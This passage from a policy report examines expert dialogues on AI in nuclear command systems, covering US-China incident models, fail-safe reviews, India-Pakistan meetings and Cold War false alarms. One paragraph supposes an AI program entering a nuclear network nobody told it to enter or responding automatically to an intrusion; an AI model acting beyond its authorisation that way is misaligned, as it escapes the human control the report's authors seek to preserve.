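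The third method starts with the systems closest to military use. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, considers this the most practical method but warns that an immature technology may suddenly enter service. Sun would therefore start with the mature systems and keep monitoring the others. This approach seems best for nuclear command, where early warning and intelligence analysis are likely to adopt AI long before systems that issue launch orders. Sisson sees no basis for expecting any one method to work better than the others.

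### A false warning in the model

A false warning fits the first phase of Sisson's model. Suppose Chinese warning software classifies several heat signals as American missiles. If sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the mistake, it was natural distortion. If the developers had mislabelled some training images, it was an identifiable error. If nobody can explain the classification, it was an unidentifiable error. If American hackers had corrupted the data, it was a deliberate government use of a cyber weapon. The officers on duty would have to respond before they knew the cause.

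The next two phases fit less well. The only action is an alert on a Chinese screen, which the United States cannot see and which has not killed anyone or damaged anything. Any harm depends on whether Chinese leaders respond by waiting, dispersing their mobile missiles or launching. In the fictional case of the dead pilot, by contrast, the damage comes first.

American satellites might then detect the missiles leaving their bases. Knowing that it had not attacked, the United States would see a sudden mobilisation with no apparent cause, which would look like the start of a crisis. If it raised its own alert level, China would have new evidence that the original warning was correct. The American glossary's definition of an out-of-control crisis includes this kind of confusion, in which governments cannot confidently judge whether the other side's escalation is intentional.

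A false warning is easier to stop than most accidents because nothing irreversible has happened yet, but it may be harder to recognise as an accident. Preparing for one would include having an independent sensor to check the alert against, a response that does not alarm the other side, and a way to ask whether an attack is under way. Governance might prevent a false warning but can do little once one has occurred.

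### Kahl's list

In a reply published with Sisson's model, Kahl described a "double-distinguishability problem". AI software that can serve as a weapon may sit in civilian as well as military networks, and from the outside a drone that uses AI looks much like one that does not. Although this makes limits hard to verify, Kahl thought the two governments could look for "no-regrets" measures and suggested eight possibilities:

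- a shared classification of AI failures and incidents;
- shared definitions of dangerous actions, including intentional and accidental disruption;
- an exchange of testing principles and procedures, but not code;
- advance notice of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms, and a report afterwards on the safety lessons;
- standard procedures for communicating when an AI system has unintended effects;
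- a promise not to fake official communications with AI, plus an agreed way to verify a text or a voice;
- human authorisation for any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when fighter jets intercept a foreign aircraft;
- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3, which would supplement the leaders' 2024 statement on human control.

The communication procedures and the protection against fakes are the most useful items for handling a false warning. A Chinese officer who calls to ask about an attack needs to know that the American voice on the line is real. Without an agreed way to check this, better voice imitation could make an existing hotline less useful.

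The NC3 pledge addresses a different danger, the use of AI to disrupt a nuclear command network. It would not prevent a country's own software from making a mistake, and a state under apparent attack would hardly rely on its attacker's promise. The pledge would be most useful in peacetime, when it could discourage military planners from building such tools. Oddly, it would not forbid human hackers from disrupting the same networks.

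### The Chinese replies

Sun thought Sisson's model needed more technical detail and more politics. Sun proposed a log of errors and regular reports on cases where an AI system's decision differed sharply from the expected outcome, such as a missile defence system that failed to recognise an incoming threat. Sun also objected to human control that is only a formality, and wanted states to be able to show that the person can really intervene.

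But Sun's own rule for different systems would require a human only "in or on the loop" for nuclear command, and would let some intelligence and surveillance systems gradually operate without one. "On the loop" is a surprisingly loose standard for nuclear weapons, because the machine may proceed unless someone stops it. Early warning is also a form of surveillance, so if officials sorted systems by type, they might allow full automation in the part of the chain where a false alarm begins. Sun mentioned only "certain" surveillance systems and may not have had missile warning in mind, but a written rule would have to exclude missile warning from full automation.

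Sun also doubted that states could separate nuclear from conventional systems, since some missiles, bombers and communication satellites are used for both. The alternative would be to improve how each side judges the other's intentions in real time, using several kinds of data and a crisis channel that helps distinguish a malfunction from an attack.

Xiao's reply was mostly about politics and drew on the idea of a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Washington describes its export controls on AI technology as a security measure, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. Xiao considered rebuilding basic trust the only viable way forward, and suggested that the two countries identify the subjects too sensitive for cooperation and work together on the rest.

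The American participant R. David Edelman gave a different account in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), describing a dialogue based on mutual interest rather than trust. The history of the meetings mostly supports Edelman, because they continued for seven years while relations were often poor. Xiao has acknowledged this, and by September 2026 was arguing for practical cooperation despite distrust. But mutual interest has limits. Xiao also recalled that new sanctions made the discussions harder, and Ryan Hass of Brookings said some rounds seemed to make no progress.

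Sisson acknowledged that the model left out the technical detail and the politics. It was meant to help people from both countries prepare for a time when cooperation is easier, not to predict a crisis.

### Spying on a command network

Kahl's pledge does not settle whether spying counts as interference. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies had earlier organised a three-year study of a closely related problem by American and Chinese experts. Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021) published it as *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*. Lu Chuanying, one of its seven authors, also belongs to the Tsinghua team.

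The study examined cyber operations, with or without AI. According to the South China Morning Post, the experts found that both countries underestimated the danger that a cyberattack on nuclear systems could lead to conflict and had no effective mechanism for dealing with it.

Espionage can cause this danger even if the spy does not intend to attack. An intruder has to find a weakness in a command network, get inside and stay hidden, whether the aim is to read messages or to disable the network. A defender who finds the hidden software may be able to see that it copies files, but cannot be sure that its owner will not later instruct it to shut the network down. The defender can investigate for weeks in peacetime, but in a crisis leaders may conclude that the enemy is preparing to cut them off from their missiles and that they should act while their orders still get through.

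Dual-use equipment makes the problem worse. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) pointed out that the United States might attack Russian early-warning radars in a conventional war to protect its own satellites, because the radars also track objects in space. Russia could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Cyber operations against such systems might be especially risky, and China seemed particularly concerned about them.

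AI could make this ambiguity worse. A program that searches for weaknesses on its own might enter a nuclear network that nobody told it to enter, and a defensive program might respond to an intrusion automatically, before anyone has decided whether it is espionage. But the ambiguity exists without AI, so a pledge limited to AI would leave most of it in place.

Some remedies do not require an agreement. In *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, Perkovich and Levite (2021) urged each government to act quickly on its own. A government could, for example, require senior political approval before its spies enter a rival's nuclear network. That would reduce the number of intrusions, though the rival would have no way to know it.

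### Red lines in 2026

By June 2026 Sun had concluded that "a complete ban on AI in NC3" was unrealistic. Sun thought the two countries should also consider the benefits of AI in nuclear systems and needed to find red lines both could accept. Their experts could divide nuclear operations into separate steps of deployment and decision, and identify the risks at each. They could also encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control.

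This position is more permissive than the one in the five-power summary of February 2025, which would keep neural networks out of nuclear systems altogether. It is probably also closer to what governments will do. AsiaOne quotes a February 2026 assessment by Lora Saalman of SIPRI that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Anyone drawing a red line would still face the five-power experts' question of whether it should cover only the launch decision or also warning and briefing.

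In September 2026, Sisson and Jiang each proposed red lines in the paired essays of Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted to ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and called for protection of energy, finance and health care. Jiang also called for a shared definition of meaningful human control, since the two countries could otherwise use the same words for different levels of autonomy, a problem the parallel glossaries had revealed but not solved.

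Sisson's rule and Jiang's ban on autonomous attacks are weaker than Kahl's pledge in one respect. They would still allow AI to be used to interfere with nuclear command if a person gave the order, which Kahl would have ruled out. They could prevent a runaway program from starting a crisis, and a military that wants to keep its cyber options may find them easier to accept. But if a country's command network is failing under attack, it gains little from knowing that a person ordered the attack.

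Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If one side's defensive software reacted automatically and the other mistook this for an attack, a caller could explain that the action was accidental or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned whether such a line would work, because Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Freeman thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days. Xiao has suggested starting more modestly, with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. These contacts could help with a missile warning only if they had permission to answer before their leaders settled on a position.

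## The Chinese-American dialogue on nuclear fail-safe reviews

Since 2024, American and Chinese experts have met three times in Beijing, mainly to discuss fail-safe reviews. In such a review, a state examines its own safeguards against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon, and then repairs the weaknesses it finds. Unlike a crisis hotline, a review does not depend on the rival's cooperation. The five-power experts also recommended these reviews, but as one measure among many.

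The Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank, hosts the dialogue in partnership with the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a Seoul-based group of former officials and experts, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-founded NTI, first proposed in March 2020 that all nuclear-armed states conduct fail-safe reviews, according to APLN's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific* (2025). NTI has campaigned for them ever since and pays for APLN's part in the project, so the dialogue exists partly to promote a conclusion NTI had already reached.

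### A term that is hard to translate

"Fail-safe" was originally an engineering term. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) describes how the US Air Force applied it to nuclear bombers in 1958. During an alert, the bombers would take off towards their targets but turn back unless they received a specific order to continue, so they would return home if the radio failed. The Soviet Perimeter system had the opposite logic, since a loss of contact with Moscow was one of the conditions for a launch.

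The term now covers three kinds of risk, which China-US Focus distinguishes. Unauthorised use could result from terrorism or sabotage. Inadvertent use could result from careless staff or faulty equipment. Mistaken use happens when leaders give a valid order for a bad reason, such as a false alarm.

At the first meeting, in October 2024, the participants found that "fail-safe" is hard to translate into Chinese. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) lists four possible translations. One means preventing a loss of control over nuclear weapons. Another means managing the consequences of a nuclear weapons accident, and an official following that translation might inspect the emergency services but never the warning system. The participants thought a definition based on Chinese military terms would work better than an academic one, because political and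 military leaders would have to understand and support it.

### How a review works

As far as outsiders know, only the United States has carried out comprehensive fail-safe reviews, the first from 1990 to 1992 and the second from 2022 to 2024.

The order for a fail-safe review comes from above the organisations that run the weapons. Nunn urged President George H. W. Bush's administration to conduct the first one, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered it. In the defence authorisation act for 2022, Congress required the secretary of defense to arrange the second, an independent review similar to the first, according to Andreasen (2024) in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*.

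The government then has to find reviewers who are allowed to see secret material but are not responsible for the systems they examine. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the first committee. According to NTI's Korean-language summary, *핵무기 페일 세이프 및 위험감소 연방자문위원회 1992년 최종 보고서 요약* (2026), three working groups on security, technology and risk reduction supported the committee, and five study groups contributed work on subjects such as command and control and ways to destroy a missile by remote command. The experts in Beijing suggested that other states could use their own retired nuclear scientists, officers and defence officials.

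The first committee had to judge whether the command system prevented unauthorised use and whether it would carry out an authorised order reliably and on time, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Together, these requirements form the "always/never" rule. The second review covered the weapons, the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it.

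The Beijing participants agreed that each country's review would differ, but they discussed possible results. A state could screen the people who handle its weapons more carefully, give its leaders more time to decide, or fit missiles with a device that destroys them after a mistaken launch. However, an enemy who learned the destruct code could use it against missiles launched intentionally. The participants also mentioned promises not to use nuclear weapons first. China already has such a policy and the United States does not, so including it could turn a technical review into an old argument about doctrine.

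The public has only a redacted version of the 1992 report. Most of its findings and recommendations remain classified, though Congress received a classified briefing. According to Andreasen, the committee backed more than 50 steps. Even less is public about the second review. Berghofer wrote in October 2025 that the Trump administration had made no public statement about it, and assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed.

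Finally, someone has to carry out the recommendations. After 1992 this took several years and two presidencies, so the participants in Beijing wanted leaders to commit to the changes as well as to the review. The best-known result came in the late 1990s, when the US Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines. These devices require a code from outside the submarine, so a crew can't launch on its own initiative. But a submarine that loses contact before the code arrives may be unable to retaliate.

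The Trident devices are good evidence that a review can change equipment, but they are nearly the only public evidence, and they address unauthorised use, not false warnings. NTI calls both American reviews successful, but nobody outside the government can check whether the second one was. The 2024 summary's claim that reviews alone would "dramatically reduce nuclear risks" is much stronger than the public record supports.

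### Why the experts chose a measure nobody can see

Official talks had stalled when the dialogue began. China and the United States had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China had also long refused arms control with Washington or Moscow unless they first made deep cuts in their arsenals.

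A fail-safe review avoids these obstacles. It does not affect how many weapons a state owns. It requires no negotiation, treaty, foreign inspector or verification, and the state need not tell anyone what it found. A Chinese leader could order one without conceding anything to Washington, even while the two governments were not speaking.

The obvious objection, as with the national audits that the five-power experts proposed, is that other countries would not be reassured by a review they cannot see. A government could announce a review and never hold it, or hold one and ignore the results.

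The reply is that the reviews are mainly meant to reduce risk, not to provide reassurance. If Chinese reviewers find a software fault that would have produced a false report of an American attack, and engineers fix it, Americans are safer even though they will never hear about the fault. Christine Wormuth, the former US army secretary who now leads NTI, made this argument after the 2026 meeting. NTI quotes her as saying that reducing the risk in any country "makes all of us safer".

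This seems right for accidents, but it is weaker for decisions made out of fear. A secret review in a rival's capital does not help a leader who receives a doubtful warning in a crisis and has to guess what the rival intends. Frank O'Donnell, an adviser to APLN who supports reviews, concedes in a column summarised by APLN (2025) that they cannot replace direct strategic dialogue between leaders.

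A review with the same double mandate as the American one of 1990 may conclude that launch orders travel too slowly and recommend more automation to speed them up. The organisers' published accounts do not address this possibility. Such a recommendation would serve the "always" half of the rule but could make a rival less safe. The Beijing participants wanted leaders to have more time, but outsiders could not tell which kind of recommendation a secret committee had made.

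As a partial remedy, Berghofer suggests publishing the process and keeping the findings secret. France's defence code already sets out who is responsible for the security of its nuclear weapons and who is responsible for operating them, and the government reports to parliament on the arrangements. Publishing the process would show that someone independent was looking for faults, though not that a given fault had been fixed. Britain is more reticent, and its Parliament discussed nuclear safety and security only once in recent years, after a 2023 question from Lord Browne, a vice-chair of NTI.

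### AI as a weakness to look for

The Beijing experts treated AI as a source of new faults that a review should find, and did not propose a separate rule for it. In 2024 they were concerned that most nuclear-armed states were modernising their forces with new technology, some of it entangled with conventional forces, while AI and cyber threats were also developing. They thought these changes together could leave leaders even less time to decide. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* reports that by the second meeting they were discussing AI as a vulnerability in its own right, alongside cyber operations and satellites. At the third they compared views on how AI might create new nuclear risks and how fail-safe practices could adapt.

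Reviewers might consider the three kinds of risk in turn. For unauthorised use, they would check whether an intruder with AI tools could get into the network or forge an order. For inadvertent use, they would check whether any program connected to a weapon could send a command that nobody intended. Mistaken use takes the most work, because they would have to follow a warning from the satellite to the leader's briefing and mark every point where software selects, interprets or summarises information. They would also have to look at intelligence reports written before the crisis began, which was Shanahan's main concern.

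Fail-safe reviews have an advantage over most declarations on human control because they are broader in scope. US law required the second American review to also cover warning and assessment.

The weak point of fail-safe reviews is that they are infrequent. Thirty years passed between the end of the first American review and the start of the second. The experts who drafted the 22 testing practices wanted systems tested throughout their lives, which an occasional review can't do. But a review could check that someone else is doing this testing, and that the tests include people as well as software.

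Staffing is another problem. Retired officials know the older systems and have the independence a review needs, but few will have built or tested a neural network. A review team would need AI specialists with access to some of the country's most closely guarded secrets. The American delegation of 2026 did include Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance.

### Three meetings in a rival's capital

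The first meeting took place from 11 to 13 October 2024, and the second visit from 11 to 14 October 2025. The 2025 workshop lasted two days. APLN's *Pathways to Facilitate Global Fail-Safe* (2025) reports that the delegation spent the third day at China's foreign ministry and the Communist Party's International Department, and also met scientists from the China Institute of Atomic Energy.

Current Chinese officials attended both workshops, while the Americans were former officials and experts. In 2025 the American side included Nunn, the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, and James Ellis, a retired admiral who had led US Strategic Command. The organisers call the dialogue track two and wanted to raise it to track 1.5, but it arguably was track 1.5 already because current officials attended.

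The lopsided attendance helped both sides. Chinese officials could hear how the American reviews worked from people who could describe the process without speaking for the US government. The Americans could propose the idea directly to the government they hoped would adopt it. According to NTI, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, found the Chinese delegation at one workshop engaged and receptive, and said it had exceeded his expectations. His impression may partly reflect his hosts' politeness, but the Chinese side's willingness to meet again supports it.

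Holding the meetings in Beijing rather than in a neutral country probably helped, because Chinese officials could attend without travelling abroad and the visitors could call on ministries the next day. Through APLN, former officials from elsewhere in Asia also took part. But the dialogue has never met in Washington, where American officials could attend just as easily.

### What became of the 2025 workplan

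The second meeting produced a workplan with six items. The simplest was to hold a third dialogue in Beijing in about October 2026. The meeting took place on 9 and 10 November, with Wormuth leading the Americans. The participants worked on principles for how reviews should operate.

The organisers also wanted a statement supporting fail-safe measures from the Chinese and American governments, or from all the P5 governments, but they achieved only an unofficial one. In February 2026, 75 former officials and experts signed *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), which the European Leadership Network (ELN), Grandview, APLN, NTI and a group of European and American security figures issued together. APLN's *A New Push for Nuclear Fail-Safe Measures* (2026) dates the statement's release to that month's Munich Security Conference. The signatories warned that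 AI in warning, threat assessment and decision-making could make nuclear use more likely, and asked the P5 for a joint statement connected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in April. That conference ended without an agreed document, although the workplan had allowed for a P5 statement to come later.

The plan also included outreach to nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, building on workshops that APLN had held with Indian and Pakistani experts before October 2025. It proposed that whichever side had the closer relationship with a country should lead, which presumably means China for Pakistan and the United States for India. The participants worried that such talks might seem to recognise these countries as nuclear powers. A former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former chief of Pakistan's army supported the February statement.

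There is less evidence of the move to track 1.5. The Chinese side had invited American experts to a 2026 arms control forum in Changsha, hosted by the defence ministry, which would have brought them closer to the people who run China's weapons. NTI's account of the November meeting mentions neither the forum nor a change of format. It describes the Chinese participants as experts and former officials, so the dialogue may even have moved further from government. The organisers had set 2027 as the deadline for a possible workshop with experts from all the P5 countries.

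The most important item was to promote a review in China and persuade Washington to act on the findings of its own review. In November 2026 the participants were still discussing how to encourage governments to conduct reviews, which suggests that Beijing had not committed to one. Nine days after the participants finished, Presidents Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association points out that their statement included no steps for managing those risks.

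## Indian and Pakistani experts meeting in third countries

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but they seldom hold official talks about them. India broke off security talks after gunmen attacked Mumbai in 2008, according to the Canadian site Disarming Conflict. Official contact was still stalled or infrequent in 2023, according to BASIC's *Exploring Nuclear Risk Reduction Pathways in Southern Asia through Nuclear Responsibilities*. Retired officials, officers and scholars from the two countries have kept meeting abroad. They have talked mostly about missiles and crises, and little has been published about their discussions of AI in nuclear command.

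### The Colombo workshop

The best-documented discussion of AI took place in Colombo, Sri Lanka, on 25 and 26 February 2019. SIPRI and a local partner, the Pathfinder Foundation, brought together more than 30 academics, diplomats, lawyers, officers and technical specialists. They came from India, Pakistan, China, Russia, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Taiwan, the United States and the European Union. The workshop was part of a two-year project on machine learning and nuclear risk. Participants gave presentations and built crisis scenarios in small groups.

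Indian and Pakistani experts met at the workshop, in a third country, during a military crisis between their own. A suicide bomber had killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir on 14 February, and Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan on the workshop's second day, although most of the experts had presumably arrived before the raid. Neutral ground was not essential for the Indians, since SIPRI records that Indian and Pakistani experts had both attended the project's previous workshop in Beijing, and China is India's other nuclear rival.

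In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Topychkanov (2020) published essays by eight participants under their own names, but did not name the people whose remarks he reported from the discussion. The eight were two Indians, one Pakistani, two Sri Lankans, two Russians (including Topychkanov) and a Dutch researcher. None was Chinese, which is a serious gap because India worries more about China's arsenal than about Pakistan's.

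### Automation in warning and command

In 1988, before India had declared a nuclear arsenal, an Indian minister warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command systems "stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated".

Three decades later Kritika Roy, a researcher at a defence institute in New Delhi, thought machine learning could help early-warning systems detect threats. Roy expected India to take many years to adopt machine learning in its most critical systems, because Indian military procurement avoids risk. Roy worried most about unpredictability, citing the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another in ways nobody had intended. Warning systems on opposite sides of a border could conceivably do the same, each treating the other's reaction as new evidence of an attack.

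Saima Aman Sial, a researcher in Islamabad, began with Pakistan's fear of an Indian first strike, which gives it a reason to want better early warning and faster decision aids. According to an account Sial quotes, Pakistan already has a "fully automated" Strategic Command and Control Support System. That phrase is misleading, because the system's described purpose is to show leaders the state of their strategic forces around the clock, not to make decisions. Topychkanov could not establish how much AI it contains. Sial expected political leaders to keep the launch decision however little time they had, and thought humans should never give up control of strategic command.

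No author recommended automating a nuclear launch. They disagreed more about which uses of AI were dangerous. Sial worried that India could use AI to find and hit Pakistan's hidden mobile launchers, and that Pakistan would respond with more launchers or a higher state of readiness. Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, saw a need for armed robotic sentinels to guard India's disputed borders at less risk to its soldiers. Topychkanov objected that the other side might mistake the deployment of these robots for preparations to attack.

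Dmitry Stefanovich, the other Russian author, warned that commanders who stay in the loop may still depend entirely on data from machines. Sial called Perimeter fully automated, but Stefanovich wrote that people are always in its decision loop. He added that a fully automatic launch is feasible and that parts of such a system may already exist.

The contributors did not think AI could cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, but most wanted governments to act early. Yanitra Kumaraguru, a law lecturer in Colombo, argued for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Her proposal would require a human operator to have a clear understanding of the situation, the necessary information and enough time to decide. Topychkanov replied that neither India nor Pakistan would find a ban attractive and that nobody had settled how to verify one.

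Malinda Meegoda, also from Colombo, preferred smaller measures among China, India and Pakistan. These included centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks and an agreement on incidents at sea, which Topychkanov thought should also cover autonomous weapons. Meegoda doubted that even good measures would last without progress on the border disputes. Sial, Stefanovich and Topychkanov all wanted a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrine that included AI. Experts from China, India and Pakistan already held track-two meetings, but according to Topychkanov they avoided discussing nuclear weapons and emerging technology directly.

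### What a ten-minute flight leaves

Meegoda put ballistic missile flight times in South Asia at under ten minutes, compared with about 30 between Russia and the United States. The time left for a leader to decide is the flight time minus the time needed to detect the launch, alert a command centre, assess the warning, reach the leader, send a launch order and carry it out.

As a rough illustration, suppose the alert takes three minutes, the lower end of the Pentagon's estimate for China. That is probably too short for India, which in 2019 was still working towards the kind of warning satellites China has. Suppose also that assessment takes two minutes, and the order and launch another two. The last column shows the effect of software halving the five minutes for alert and assessment.

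| Flight time | Left for the decision | Left with faster software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 1 minute | 3.5 minutes |
| 6 minutes | none | 1.5 minutes |

The table shows why automation could be more tempting in South Asia than in Washington. Saving two and a half minutes would nearly double a leader's time to decide in the ten-minute case, but would make much less difference with a 30-minute flight. But the software would save time partly by replacing human checks. Topychkanov thought that warning systems at an early stage of development would carry a high risk of false alarms, and that South Asia's geography left no time to double-check them. Kumaraguru's condition that there be enough time would be very hard to meet in any of the table's cases.

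The arithmetic matters less if a country cannot launch that quickly. Sial explained that in peacetime Pakistan keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, with the warheads controlled by a separate organisation, the Strategic Plans Division. Few weapons, if any, would therefore be ready to fire if a false alarm occurred then. This protection weakens if Pakistan assembles its weapons in a crisis, and Sial expected it to disappear for weapons deployed at sea, where separation is not technically feasible. AI's influence on the order to assemble may matter more than its influence on the order to launch, because leaders would probably base the order to assemble on days of intelligence reports rather than a single alarm.

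Before the interest in AI, participants in an India-Pakistan project feared that political, technical and doctrinal changes were shortening the time for decisions in a crisis (Atlantic Council, 2012).

Dual-capable weapons, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, pose another difficulty. Both countries used dual-capable combat aircraft in the February 2019 crisis. A neural network might correctly identify an approaching aircraft or missile but not what it carries. Better detection would not solve this problem, and Topychkanov expected dual-capable drones to add to it.

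Secrecy makes this harder to discuss. Researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid writing about possible failures in their own country's arsenal, because they might seem to be exposing its weaknesses. Sial pointed out that each country may plan its forces around what it imagines the other has done with AI. A dialogue could correct some of these guesses, but only if its participants know the truth and are allowed to share it.

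### The Ottawa Dialogue

Peter Jones, a professor at the University of Ottawa, has brought Indians and Pakistanis together since 2009 through the Ottawa Dialogue. The first round met in Ottawa, the second in Bangkok and the third in Copenhagen, according to the Indian news site Rediff. Another met at Stanford University in July 2011, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Ottawa Dialogue Recommends Nuclear Agreements for India and Pakistan*. Jacob (2011) lists among the participants a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a retired brigadier who had directed arms control at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division.

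The host countries sometimes had a stake in the talks. The Danish foreign ministry and a centre at the US National Defense University sponsored one of the Copenhagen meetings, according to the University of Ottawa's *India–Pakistan experts agree on steps to lower nuclear tension* (2013).

In 2010 the group recommended five steps to stabilise the nuclear relationship, including talks on new technologies. It later proposed that both countries forgo missiles with multiple warheads, and in 2013 it agreed on a set of "Elements of Strategic Stability". The Stimson Center, an American think tank, pointed out that an earlier track-two group had agreed on a similar list, which included risk reduction centres. Meegoda was still proposing such centres in 2019.

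When the group met in Copenhagen in December 2011 to consider emerging technologies, it looked at missile defence and cruise missiles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In those years, its talks on new technologies were not about AI. The University of Ottawa's *Unofficial diplomacy* says the India-Pakistan meetings continue discreetly and now also cover "other challenges", which it does not name. AI may be one of them. Jones has said that the group tries to pass its ideas to governments quietly, which is a sensible way to influence officials but leaves outsiders with little to examine.

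### AI on the agenda in Manama and Istanbul

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, put AI on the agenda more openly. With British government funding, it held meetings of Indian and Pakistani experts in Manama, Bahrain, in November 2024 and in Istanbul in February 2025. BASIC describes the meetings as "track 2/1.5". Istanbul was not a fully neutral venue, since Turkey sides with Pakistan over Kashmir.

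Before the meetings, Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio (2025), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia*, asked experts to rate how 11 technologies would affect the two countries' ability to prevent and manage crises. A score of 1 was very negative and 7 very positive. The average scores for preventing crises included these:

| Technology | Indian experts | Pakistani experts |
|---|---|---|
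| AI for command, intelligence and surveillance | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| AI for information warfare | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Missile defence | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 | 2.3 |

The Indian and Pakistani experts largely agreed about AI but disagreed about missiles. They thought AI did more harm in propaganda than in command systems, where they rated its effect as neutral on average. A neutral average can also result from strong opposing opinions. The sample was small, with 13 Indians and 20 Pakistanis, many of whom BASIC or its contacts already knew.

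Repussard suspected that people judge a technology more favourably when their own country leads in it. India clearly leads Pakistan in missile defence and hypersonic weapons. If that explains why Indian and Pakistani experts differ over those weapons, a visible Indian lead in AI for command systems may end their agreement on that technology.

An exchange in Manama showed the same bias. A participant from one country said that its quantum computing research was no threat because it was only for defence against cyberattacks. A participant from the other replied that the same technology would make cyberattacks more powerful. One country's good intentions do little to reassure the other when the technology can be used for both defence and attack. A limit that reassured Pakistan could also leave India more exposed to China, its larger rival.

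In Istanbul the experts discussed several measures for nuclear command:

- a commitment by each country, or by both together, to keep a human in the loop for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3);
- an extension of their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, so that it would also forbid cyberattacks on NC3 and related satellites;
- use of the existing military hotline to raise worries about AI in nuclear decisions;
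- a joint working group of technical experts and policymakers on new technologies.

Some participants thought a promise of human control was politically unworkable unless the five recognised nuclear powers acted first. They feared that India and Pakistan would restrain themselves while others did not. But the five powers had failed to agree on such a declaration.

The extension of the 1988 agreement builds on the two governments' practice of exchanging lists of nuclear installations every January. Listing command networks would be awkward, because identifying command centres and data links would help an attacker. But without a list, an intruder could claim not to have known that a network was nuclear. The countries could still adopt the ban as a general promise, though, like the existing agreement, it would have no means of verification.

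### The conflict of May 2025

BASIC published these proposals in April 2025. That month gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, and from 7 to 10 May India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft. The fighting stopped after the two directors general of military operations spoke by telephone. The Istanbul experts had wanted to use this official channel for concerns about AI, but a call might come too late for a missile that lands in ten minutes.

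Repussard and colleagues had warned that each crisis was going further than the last because both sides were confident they could control escalation, and had asked how much past restraint was due to luck. The May fighting fits that warning, since the strikes went well beyond those of 2019. In an article that BASIC circulated that June, two of the report's contributors, Chiara Cervasio and Nicholas Wheeler, analysed how the countries had de-escalated.

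The weapons used in May were conventional, and several experts expect AI to affect nuclear risk in South Asia mainly through such weapons. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* argues that AI does not yet run launch systems there, but that its use in conventional forces can leave less time for decisions and make attacks easier to deny. The Indian analyst Sethi (2026) shares the five-power experts' concern that AI could make a country doubt whether its nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

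## What evidence shows about the risks the experts named

The experts in these dialogues repeatedly raised the dangers of false warnings, too much trust in machines, faster escalation and manipulated data, but the evidence for these is uneven. False warnings of nuclear attack have happened several times. Experiments have measured how often people follow bad advice from a machine, though the participants were only identifying pictures of aircraft. Researchers have shown that attackers can corrupt AI systems, but there is no public case of this happening to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The fear that AI will speed up escalation rests mostly on judgement, because language models playing war games are a poor guide to how governments would act in a crisis.

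### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had entered NORAD's live warning system, which sent it to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, the headquarters that then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

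On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any pattern, the screens at different command posts didn't match, and the sensors had detected nothing. NORAD's computers constantly sent routine messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

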